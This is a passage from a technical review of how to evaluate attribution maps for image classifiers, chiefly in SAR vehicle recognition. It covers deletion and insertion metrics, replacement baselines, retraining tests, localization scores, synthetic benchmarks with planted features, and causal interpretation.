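|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Top-ranked pixels removed, in growing amounts | Low score | Average |
| Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored, in growing amounts | High score | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets removed | Fall in score, paired with the set's importance | Correlation |
| Infidelity | Random changes | Small squared error in the predicted fall | Average |
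| Sufficiency | Only the selected part kept | Small fall in score | One comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected part removed | Large fall in score | One comparison |

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people have to justify these choices by how the explanation will be used. Their test case is the notice of main reasons that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed picking the reasons with Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two problems, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either of the unlisted problems would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one.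 The split is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it can mislead an applicant who is looking for an error to correct.

In ATR, an operator who checks only the highlighted part of a vehicle needs that part to be enough to produce the label, which sufficiency measures. A safety assessor who wants to know whether a network depends on the grass should remove the grass and measure how far the network's confidence falls, as comprehensiveness does. A small fall would not prove that the network ignores grass, because it may have relied on other evidence once the grass was gone.

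Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, are more optimistic about finding a single best answer. They put ten faithfulness metrics into one framework and proved that a single map would be optimal on all of them, assuming that some map exists in which the total importance of every collection of regions matches the effect of removing it. They trained a network to produce maps close to this ideal, and it had the best overall faithfulness on 12 tasks involving images, text and tables.

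The T-72 example violates the assumption Guo and colleagues make. Hiding the turret and barrel lowers the score by 0.75, while hiding the turret and hull lowers it by only 0.25, so the barrel must be rated more important than the hull. But hiding the hull and shadow lowers the score by 0.35, while hiding the barrel and shadow lowers it by only 0.10, so the hull must be rated more important than the barrel. No map can satisfy both requirements. A network trained as they propose may still do well on average, but the proof doesn't apply to decisions like this one, where one piece of evidence can replace another.

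### The problem with removing pixels

All these metrics change the image, and most fill the removed area with black, grey, a blur or noise. Such images are rare in training, so a fall in the score may come from lost evidence or just from the network handling an unfamiliar image badly.

On SAR chips, black causes the same problem for the metrics as for RISE's masks. If a network relies on a tank's shadow and a map correctly ranks the shadow first, deletion with black barely changes the chip, so the network's score stays high and the map looks bad. Another map could wrongly rank plain grass first and look good, because the black patch resembles a second shadow and lowers the network's score.

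Shaya reviews earlier MSTAR results that suggest how large the effect could be. In one study, removing the clutter cut a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as low as the 27% it reached with the vehicle masked. In another, replacing the clutter with different clutter left accuracy at 50–60%. So part of the fall to 33% may come from the image being unnatural rather than from the loss of useful background, although the two studies may also have differed in other ways.

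A common response is to use several baselines. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-brightness and blurred replacements. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one baseline, but it can hide disagreements between them, and none of the three reproduces radar speckle.

*Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class Activation Mapping* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents SCC-CAM. The method adds clutter-like noise from a Rayleigh distribution, a common statistical model of SAR background, and strengthens it until the network changes its label. The feature maps whose activations have changed most by that point get the largest weights in the attribution map.

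The test of the maps blacked out everything outside the marked region and measured the fall in the network's confidence. On MSTAR, confidence fell by between 42% and 61% on average, depending on the network and method. SCC-CAM had the smallest fall each time. Falls this large could mean that the maps left out important evidence or that the black surroundings disrupted the network, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

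Cui and colleagues also point out that a map can do well on this test by marking almost the whole image, so they multiply the fall in confidence by the share of the image that the map marks. On one of their three networks, Score-CAM scored better than Grad-CAM++ before this correction (43.3% against 46.0%, where lower is better) but worse after it (2.06% against 1.82%). However, the correction is seriously flawed because a map that marks nothing has an area of zero, so it gets a perfect score however far the confidence falls.

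### How much does the replacement matter?

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured the effect on a vision transformer that sorted breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They produced maps with several methods for 116 test scans, then calculated deletion scores using four ways of removing information. Two replaced pixels with black or white values outside the range of the real scans. The third, minimum intensity, used the darkest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the pixels unchanged and stopped the transformer from using the chosen patches in its calculations.

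The table gives some of their deletion scores, where lower is better. "Random" removes patches in random order.

| Ranking method | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
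| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout (attention rollout combined with gradients) ranked first when the replacement was black. Grad-CAM ranked first with minimum intensity and white, and the two methods tied with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. However, the change in first place is small, because the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap in every column.

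The gap between the methods and random removal changed much more. With black, the best method beat random by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176. A researcher who tested only with black might have concluded that none of the maps contained much information.

Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it removes a patch from the calculation without filling in new pixels. But it requires access to the network's internals and works only on transformers, while many of the SAR networks described so far are convolutional. The study also covers only one task, on which the network was right 57% of the time.

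Much of Grad-CAM's lead came from using maps specific to one class, which ordinary attention rollout does not produce. To compare the two fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes. Its deletion score with attention masking then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind attention rollout's 0.413.

### Retraining the network

Another solution is to train a new network on the altered images. ROAR (remove and retrain), from 2019, does this after making a map for every training and test image and removing the highest-ranked pixels from each. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels contained information that the new network couldn't get from the remaining ones. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several attribution methods did about as well on ROAR as random rankings.

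Comparing explanation methods this way takes a lot of computation. Testing nine methods at five levels of removal, with three training runs each, would mean training 135 networks. Each method must also produce a map for every chip. The standard MSTAR split has 6,874 chips, so a RISE-style method with 5,000 masks per chip would need about 34 million runs of the network to make its maps.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. The new network may learn to use features that the original ignored, so ROAR measures where useful information is in the data and is only indirect evidence about the network in service. Removing pixels can also leave a clue, because if a mask follows the outline of a tank, a new network can learn to recognise the tank-shaped hole. ROAD, a later test, avoids retraining and fills the gaps with values estimated from nearby pixels, plus some noise.

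Cui and colleagues tried the opposite of ROAR on MSTAR. They trained three networks on only the regions that SCC-CAM had marked, then tested them on whole chips. Accuracy was between 76% and 81%, compared with 96% to 98% after training on whole chips. The marked regions therefore contained useful information, but some of the loss in accuracy may have come from the mismatch between training and test images.

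### Localization metrics

Several localization metrics are in common use. They compare the map with a box or outline around the object. This doesn't require running the network again, so it avoids the removal problem.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Pointing game | Whether the single most important pixel is inside the region |
| Energy-based pointing game, or relevance mass accuracy | The share of the map's total importance inside the region |
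| Relevance rank accuracy | For a region of $n$ pixels, the share of the top $n$ pixels that are inside it |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | How well importance separates pixels inside the region from those outside |
| Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) | The average importance inside the region, after putting the map on a standard scale |
| Information gain | How much better than a baseline map the map predicts the region's pixels |

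The energy-based pointing game, for example, divides the importance inside a box $B$ by the total:

$$\mathrm{EBPG} = \frac{\sum_{i\in B}\phi_i}{\sum_{i}\phi_i}$$

None of these metrics tests whether the network used the highlighted pixels. *READ* (2026), a study of video explanations, included a control map that always marks the centre of the frame. The map got substantial localization scores because people tend to film objects near the centre, and it would probably do even better on MSTAR's centred vehicles. *READ* also replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. This distinguished the control from every real method, because their maps changed substantially while the control map stayed exactly the same.

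In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) compared localization and faithfulness directly. They trained two versions of a network to classify brain tumours in 3,064 MRI slices. One was trained normally, and the other was also trained to give consistent Grad-CAM maps when the image was flipped or cropped.

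| Metric | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Importance inside the tumour (higher is better) | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal by superpixel (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Localization clearly improved, but one faithfulness metric got better, one got worse and one didn't change. The changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the usual variation between groups of patients, so they are weak evidence that faithfulness changed. Akter and colleagues also note that earlier researchers predicted the tumour type in these images from information outside the tumour. An accurate map of a network that did this should highlight some of the area outside the tumour, which would lower the map's localization score.

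SAR networks can use evidence outside the vehicle too. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) notes that shadows and spots of interference can affect decisions on MSTAR. A metric that counts only the vehicle as correct would penalise an explanation map that accurately showed their influence.

*IRASNet* (2024) uses localization as evidence about a network. It presents a SAR classifier built to ignore clutter, reports that SHAP gave clutter less weight in this network than in rival ones, and concludes that the design worked. That conclusion may be true, but it depends on the SHAP maps being faithful. Changing the clutter and measuring the effect on the label would be a more direct test. Bauer and colleagues argue that localization should describe what a network appears to use, not test the attribution method. Even then, someone must first establish that the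 maps are faithful.

*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) uses two scores for explanations of networks that label every pixel. One measures how much confidence falls when the pixels ranked most important inside the target are removed. The other measures leakage, the importance the map assigns outside the target. Separate scores are useful because high leakage alone could mean that the network really does use the surroundings, while high leakage with a small fall in confidence is a warning that the map may be wrong.

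### Scoring explanations of detectors

Ordinary deletion can fail when an image contains several objects of the same class. Suppose a map explains why a detector found one of three trucks. Deletion hides that truck, but the detector still finds the other two, so the highest "truck" score barely drops and the map gets a poor deletion score even if it is accurate.

Petsiuk and colleagues dealt with this by tracking the D-RISE similarity score, which includes the position of the box. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* defines a similar metric called D-Deletion. After each removal step $k$, it keeps only the candidate boxes that have the right class and overlap the original box enough, then records the highest confidence among them:

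$$\text{D-Deletion} = \mathrm{AUC}_k\Big(\max_j\; O_j\cdot \mathbf{1}[C_j=C_t]\cdot \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{IoU}(L_t,L_j)>\gamma]\Big)$$

$C_t$ and $L_t$ are the class and box of the original detection. $C_j$, $L_j$ and $O_j$ are the class, box and confidence of a candidate, and $\gamma$ is the minimum overlap. Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The difference was large in pictures of a robot's workbench with several identical batteries. For single batteries, D-RISE had a poor deletion score of 0.62 but a good D-Deletion score of 0.03. When scores were averaged over all five types of object on the bench, the best method depended on the metric.

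| Metric | LIME | RISE | D-RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | **0.200** | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| D-Deletion (lower is better) | 0.084 | 0.147 | **0.034** |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 77% | 67% | **97%** |
| Importance inside the box (higher is better) | **16.0%** | 3.1% | 4.2% |

The dataset had only seven images, so the figures are weak evidence of which method is better in general. But D-Deletion is the more relevant of the two deletion metrics for judging explanations of why the detector found a particular object.

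A safety assessor has to count a missing explanation of a person as a failure, and another result from the same study shows why. In pictures of a person working with a robot arm, a sliding-window method appeared to put up to 98% of its importance inside the box, against about 11% for D-RISE. But it had produced no explanation for the people, and the average left those cases out.

*PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) scores insertion and deletion separately for the detector's class confidence and its box overlap, which can show that a map explains the label well but the position badly. For objects that the detector misclassified or found with low confidence, the paper measures how often the map can guide the detector to a correct result. Its localization scores cover only correct detections, so they give no evidence about misses or false alarms.

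### The Sandia study

Bauer and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran one of the broadest comparisons of explanation methods on SAR vehicle chips. They trained six networks, ranging in size from ShuffleNet, with about 350,000 parameters, to VGG16. The networks trained on SAMPLE's synthetic chips and were tested on the measured ones, where their accuracy ranged from 87% to 94%.

They applied nine attribution methods to 400 chips: plain gradients, Input×Gradient, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, DeepLIFT, deconvolution, occlusion, feature ablation and KernelSHAP. DeepLIFT divides the change in output relative to a baseline image among the inputs, and deconvolution runs the network's filters in reverse. The researchers then scored each pairing of network and method with four metrics, each of a different type.

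| Type | Metric | What it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness correlation | Whether importance matches the fall in the score | High |
| Robustness | Average sensitivity | How much the map changes after a slight change to the image | Low |
| Complexity | Sparseness | How concentrated the map is in a few pixels | High |
| Randomization | Random logits | How similar the maps for the real label and a random label are | Low |

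The ranking of the networks by faithfulness changed with the attribution method. MNASNet, one of the smaller networks, had maps that were among the less faithful for most methods, but it did much better with Input×Gradient. Only the two EfficientNet networks appeared to have faithful maps with deconvolution, while all six networks did with feature ablation.

How well a method scored also depended on the metric. Plain gradients scored low on faithfulness for every network but did well on sparseness. An analyst might prefer these maps because they are concentrated and easy to read, even though they reflected the network's behaviour poorly.

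Feature ablation's good result deserves some caution. It makes its map by replacing small squares and measuring the fall in the score, and faithfulness correlation tests the map in nearly the same way. If the replacement produces misleading falls, a wrong map can still do well on the metric.

Bauer and colleagues also compared localization on the vehicle and its shadow. VGG16's maps fell mostly on the vehicle, while MNASNet's showed less difference between the two. The result again depended on the metric, as VGG16's maps had almost perfect AUC scores for the vehicle but lower NSS scores. An image-processing algorithm drew the outlines of the vehicle and shadow, so errors in the outlines could also have affected the results.

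The preference for the vehicle comes partly from the method. Many of the maps used a black baseline, so they would favour the vehicle even if the network depended heavily on the shadow. The difference between VGG16 and MNASNet is more informative because both networks went through the same procedure, but it doesn't measure how much either network used the shadow.

The study concluded that no attribution method was clearly best for every SAR network, and recommended using several methods and metrics. It used the software's default settings as a demonstration, so it doesn't establish which method would perform best after careful tuning for radar.

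Other comparisons found similar disagreements. *Explainable Analysis of Deep Learning Methods for SAR Image Classification* (2022) tested explanation methods on SAR images of urban areas. Grad-CAM was the worst on sensitivity to small changes but among the top three on entropy, a measure of how spread out an explanation map is. Occlusion did well on both measures.

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, tested ten metrics and five attribution methods on three remote-sensing datasets, where the task was to label whole scenes rather than vehicles. They found that faithfulness metrics have the same problems as attribution methods that hide parts of the image. Localization metrics were unreliable for classes that cover a large area, such as a forest that fills the image, because almost any map falls on the right region. Robustness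 and randomization metrics gave more consistent results.

*Evaluation of Explanations for Object Detection Using Transformers with Sonar Data* (Manss and Elmihoub, 2025) studied detectors for underwater sonar data, which experts usually inspect by eye. It scored two explanation methods on faithfulness and localization and, like Bauer and colleagues, concluded that good explanations require more than one method.

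## Do test images with known answers solve the problem?

Test images with known answers solve only part of the problem. Researchers can build images in which they know what distinguishes the classes, then check whether an attribution map marks it. Such tests can expose methods that fail even on easy cases, and some of them avoid using unnatural, blacked-out images. But a trained network doesn't always use the feature its designers intended, so a good test also has to establish what the network used.

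### Scenes with a known relevant object

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used computer-drawn scenes of three to ten shapes on a plain grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The question determines which object matters, so the correct region can differ between questions about the same image. The test measures how much of the importance in the explanation map falls on that object, without altering the image.

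Some questions have no single correct region. To count the objects left of a cube, a network needs the cube and the objects it counts, and perhaps the others too, to rule them out. For such questions, Arras and colleagues made four versions of the correct region, ranging from a strict selection of objects to every object in the scene.

The test also assumes that the network uses the relevant object. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *AttributionLab* that high accuracy doesn't prove this. They trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% training accuracy using only the ones at the edge. An accurate map of this network would get a lower score for leaving out the objects in the centre.

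The same could happen with synthetic radar chips. If a designer gives one tank a distinctive turret and barrel, a network may reach perfect accuracy from the barrel alone. Knowing that both parts are informative doesn't show which one the network used.

### Forcing a network to use a planted feature

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, dealt with this by making all the other evidence useless. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that a bird's appearance no longer predicted its label. They then altered the images with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark. If each original label survives with probability $r$, the expected accuracy of a network that doesn't use the alteration is at most:

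$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, that comes to 50%, the same as guessing. A network that gets 95% of 200 test images right must be using the watermark, because the chance of guessing that well is less than one in $10^{40}$.

The team trained 100 networks using five kinds of image alteration: watermarks, blur, noise, and changes in brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. An accurate map of such a network should put nearly all its importance in the altered region, but none of the five methods tested did so consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of importance in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from a random map.

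The methods were often better at finding a watermark than at showing that its absence mattered. A network can assign a label because a corner has no watermark, so Zhou and colleagues count the empty corner as part of the correct region. A SAR network might recognise a truck partly by its lack of a turret, which is hard to show on a heat map.

Some earlier benchmarks did not randomise the labels. In one, which used pictures of dogs and birds, the background always matched the label, and the designers treated the background as the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on these pictures could also reach high accuracy from the animal alone. They raise a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which found that some methods are more likely than others to mark unimportant features.

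Random labels solve the problem only for the test network. They provide no evidence about what a recogniser trained on the correct labels uses. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that, before explaining the real network, developers train a test network that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it.

### Removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) drew 50 imaginary bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They can remove any part, run the trained network again and record how far the class score falls. They therefore know how much the network relies on each part, as well as which parts each species has.

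Their main test of correctness compares the falls with the importance that the map gives to each part:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

$N$ is the number of images, and $\rho_n$ is the correlation between the two rankings of the parts in image $n$. A score of 1 means the rankings always match, and 0.5 means they are unrelated on average.

The training images include birds with missing parts, so the network is familiar with birds that have no beak. Blacking out pixels on an MSTAR chip, by contrast, can produce an image unlike any the network was trained on. But like occlusion, removing one part at a time can still miss redundant evidence. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their test treats the parts as if the network processed each one separately.

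They tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Among the methods that work with many kinds of network, integrated gradients did best on average. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss relevant parts, possibly because their maps are coarse and the parts are small. The ranking of the methods also changed with the network, as in the Sandia study of SAR chips.

Every method was weak at ranking the parts, even when it found the right general area. Similarly, a map could correctly mark the upper half of a tank but be wrong about whether the turret or the barrel mattered more. Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) tested a new explanation method on it in *ConEx*.

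### Networks with hand-set weights

Zhang and colleagues removed any doubt about what the network uses by choosing its weights themselves. Their main network counts the pixels of several colours and outputs the most common one. It detects a colour with red, green and blue values $(R,G,B)$ as follows:

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

$I_R(r)$ is 1 if the pixel's red value is exactly $R$ and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms do the same for green and blue. The sum reaches 3 only when all three values match, so $C$ is 1 for the chosen colour and 0 for every other colour. Later layers add up the matches, so the researchers know exactly which pixels contribute to the total.

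Integrated gradients passed the test when the baseline was the true background colour, a grey of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255, but failed when the baseline was black, which is only slightly darker. A SAR chip has no single correct background value, because speckle makes the clutter vary from pixel to pixel.

The same network can also test the faithfulness metrics. Zhang and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by their true accuracy and by three metrics, then correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relationship. They did this for two versions of the network, one that responds only to the chosen colours and one that also responds unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, much as a trained network might.

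| Metric | Predictable network | Unpredictable network |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (similar to faithfulness correlation) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the unpredictable network, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the truth. This is direct evidence that unfamiliar images can ruin a comparison of explanation methods. The size of the effect may differ in practice, because the researchers designed the unpredictable behaviour. A hand-built network also isn't much like a trained one, so a method that passes this test may not work on a real recogniser.

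### Six traffic-sign datasets

In most real datasets, the background is correlated with the class, and researchers can't simply remove the correlation. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) did so with synthetic German traffic signs in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*. In three of their datasets, each sign appears in its likely surroundings, so a wildlife warning is usually in the countryside and a warning about children is usually in a town. Three matching datasets place the signs in random surroundings. In each group of three, the camera angle is fixed in one dataset, moderately varied in another and highly varied in the third. Every dataset has 82 kinds of sign and about 90,000 images.

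The researchers trained three types of network on each dataset and measured how much of the importance on KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM maps fell on the sign. They made all the maps from test images with likely surroundings and a fixed camera angle. The table gives the results for networks that also trained with a fixed angle.

| Network | Method | Trained on random surroundings | Trained on likely surroundings |
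|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | KernelSHAP | 65.9% | 63.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Small | Grad-CAM | 54.7% | 58.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | KernelSHAP | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 81.5% | 68.7% |
| ResNet50 | KernelSHAP | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 91.9% | 90.4% |

Across all the camera settings, the maps showed less importance on the sign for networks trained on likely surroundings in 15 of 18 comparisons. The maps therefore usually reflected the correlation in the training data. But for ConvNeXt-Small in the table, KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM gave opposite results.

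The share of importance assigned to the background also poorly predicted how much the background affected accuracy. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, training on likely surroundings lowered the share of importance Grad-CAM assigned to the sign by 13 percentage points. Yet that network was 99.86% accurate on signs in likely surroundings and 99.75% accurate on signs in random ones.

Networks trained on likely surroundings did slightly better on test images of the same kind than networks trained on random surroundings, so using the background helped as long as the surroundings followed the same pattern. But with accuracy already above 99%, the background could help only a little. A stronger shortcut might have produced clearer maps.

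Some of the importance outside the sign had a different cause, which is that a network has to find the edge between the sign and its background to tell triangles from circles. KernelSHAP put 58.3% of the importance on the sign when ConvNeXt-Small trained on every shape, and 65.7% when the network trained only on triangular signs. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that importance on the background isn't a fault in itself, and that developers should investigate why it occurs. On a SAR chip, importance just outside the vehicle could likewise come from the network using the vehicle's outline.

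Researchers can also measure reliance on the background without an explanation method. *Noise or Signal* (2020) placed objects on new backgrounds and compared accuracy on backgrounds from the object's own class with accuracy on backgrounds from a random class. The gap estimates how much a network depends on the right background, but doesn't show which part of a particular image mattered.

### Does a map mark what is important or what stands out?

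In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a useful clue. In the second, half of each class had the watermark, so it was no help. In the third, no picture had it.

The networks from the first condition relied on the watermark. Their AUC, the chance that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture, fell from 0.92 on test images where the watermark followed the same pattern as in training to 0.79 on images where it was equally common in both classes. Networks from the second condition scored 0.89 on both sets.

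The maps hardly reflected this difference. The researchers tested integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, deconvolution and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network one layer at a time. Under all three training conditions, the watermark's area typically received about twice the average importance when the watermark was visible. Its visibility explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method, while whether it had been a useful clue or an equally common mark in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

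The researchers then reversed the brightness code, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels had low ones, and trained new networks. The images contained the same information, and the networks did about as well as before. But GradientSHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was visible. Integrated gradients did the same for networks trained with watermarks. The importance these methods gave a pixel therefore depended heavily on how the software coded its brightness.

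The maps may still have been right to mark the watermark. Networks trained without it had an AUC of 0.90 on clean images but 0.85 on images from the first condition, so the watermark affected their scores. Networks from the second condition may also have had to process the watermark to discount it. But the maps couldn't distinguish these effects from the learned shortcut a developer would be looking for. The study used one common type of network and default settings, and it did not test Grad-CAM, occlusion or RISE.

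These results are a serious problem for benchmarks with conspicuous planted features. A method that marks anything bright or sharp-edged would find a watermark and score highly, even if it ignored the network. Clark and colleagues recommend planting features that blend into the image. Another safeguard is to test the method on the same feature with a network that doesn't use it, and check that the importance assigned to the feature falls.

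The study used only photographs, so its implications for radar are an inference. A method that favours bright pixels would mark a vehicle's strong reflections even if the network relied on the grass, and it would rarely mark the shadow. The map would look sensible to an analyst and score well on localization metrics. Researchers could check for this by reversing the brightness code on SAR chips and retraining. If, across several networks, accuracy stayed the same but importance moved from the vehicle to the shadow, they would have good reason to distrust the maps.

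*Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) comes close to a planted-feature test on radar. It added artificial scatterers (small points that reflect the radar beam) to images in order to fool three classifiers, then checked whether saliency maps marked them. The 10 highest-ranked pixels covered 23.5% to 73.6% of the added scatterers, and the top 50 covered 54.9% to 90.7%. But the maps might also have marked bright points that don't affect the label. Adding equally bright scatterers of that kind would test this.

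### Unknown shortcuts

The researcher in a planted-feature test knows which feature to look for, but a developer checking a new recogniser usually doesn't. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the developer's situation using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three shortcuts in a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

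To confirm that a network relied on a shortcut, they added the shortcut to images the network had placed in other classes. The network counted as relying on it if more than 85% of those images switched to the shortcut's class. It counted as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and each of the three shortcuts.

The maps usually marked the hospital tag when a network relied on it, but they often marked it for normal networks too. On the hand X-rays, the researchers scored how similar plain-gradient maps were to an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. The score was 0.65 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.56 for normal ones. None of the four attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background. When the test images did not contain the shortcut, the maps did not clearly reveal it.

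The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation. It was 3 with SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, whether or not the researchers had warned people about possible shortcuts. The only median below 3 was a 2 from people who had been warned and used TCAV, which tests whether a network responds to a concept that the user names.

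Clark and colleagues provide newer evidence of the same false alarms, using different images and a wider range of attribution methods. Their study did not test whether people could find a shortcut they had not been told about, so it is not a replication. For ATR, both studies suggest that a map is better for following up a suspected shortcut, such as the clutter in MSTAR, than for ruling out unknown ones. Even then, developers need a comparison with a network that doesn't use the suspected cue.

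### Do the results carry over to measured images?

Failure on a simple synthetic image is a good reason to doubt an explanation method, but success is weaker evidence that the method works. Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic birds, with textured parts and real backgrounds, and their results hardly changed. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) compares its software-generated traffic-sign images with a real benchmark, and the later background study describes the gap as relatively narrow. That is encouraging for training classifiers, but it doesn't show that explanation methods would rank in the same order on real signs.

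Vehicles pose a further difficulty because a particular turret almost always comes with a particular hull, whereas the FunnyBirds species are random combinations of parts. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five explanation methods on data with known answers and found that correlation between features affected the quality of the explanations more than the choice of method did. A method that works well on FunnyBirds may therefore do worse on images of tanks.

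Researchers could use SAMPLE's pairs of synthetic and measured chips to test the transfer to radar, although the pairs match unusually closely. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that SAMPLE's makers even shifted the measured images so that the vehicles lined up with the synthetic ones. Researchers could plant the same faint reflector in both versions, randomise the labels and train a network on each. If the same explanation methods did best on both, developers would have some grounds for using synthetic chips to choose a method, at least for vehicles they can model this closely.

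## Does the explanation show what caused the decision?

Causal validity involves two separate questions: what caused the network's output, and whether that cause is a property of the object. Suppose a network labels an image chip "BTR70", an armoured carrier, because of the grass around the vehicle, and the attribution map highlights the grass. The map correctly identifies the cause and so exposes a fault in the network. The grass is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the collected data but has no real connection with the object. A map that highlighted the hull would look more sensible but would hide this fault.

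Radar ATR networks trained on MSTAR make considerable use of the background clutter. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that changed the images, not from attribution maps.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal claims into three levels, and the brightness of the clutter can illustrate all of them.

An association is a pattern in existing data. For example, a network may output "BTR70" more often on chips with dark clutter. That doesn't show that the network uses the clutter, because the BTR70s may have stood on darker grass and the network may recognise them by their hulls.

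An intervention changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. A researcher could brighten the clutter in every test chip, without changing the vehicles or their shadows, and run the network again. If the network outputs "BTR70" less often, the brightness of the clutter affects its decisions.

A counterfactual is about a single case that has already happened. For example, would the network still have labelled a certain chip "BTR70" if the clutter had been brighter and everything else the same? An investigator looking into one wrong decision needs the answer for that chip. The average over all chips can't provide it, because brighter clutter might change the label to "BTR70" for some chips and away from it for just as many others, leaving the total unchanged.

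Counterfactuals about a network are unusually easy to test. A researcher can edit the image chip and run the same network on it again, whereas a doctor can't observe what would have happened if the same patient had not taken a drug. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same image, so the second run shows exactly how that edit changed the output.

Explanation methods use interventions to different degrees. Occlusion and RISE hide parts of the image, gradients describe the effect of tiny changes to it, and attention rollout doesn't alter the image at all. Even a RISE map, which is built from thousands of interventions, reduces them to one number per pixel, so a reader can't recover the individual results.

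*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists three claims that published papers have wrongly based on attributions: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's importance value, and that it matters more than another feature in the real world. Attributions can support causal claims about the world only if someone supplies a causal model, an explicit account of what affects what. For MSTAR, such a model would have to include why certain vehicles stood on certain patches of ground. Shaya notes that the collection details which might explain this are not public.

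### Limits on what attributions can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines how well attributions predict a model's response to a change in one feature. Its main result covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its importance values add up to the change in score from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's importance depends only on its own effect.

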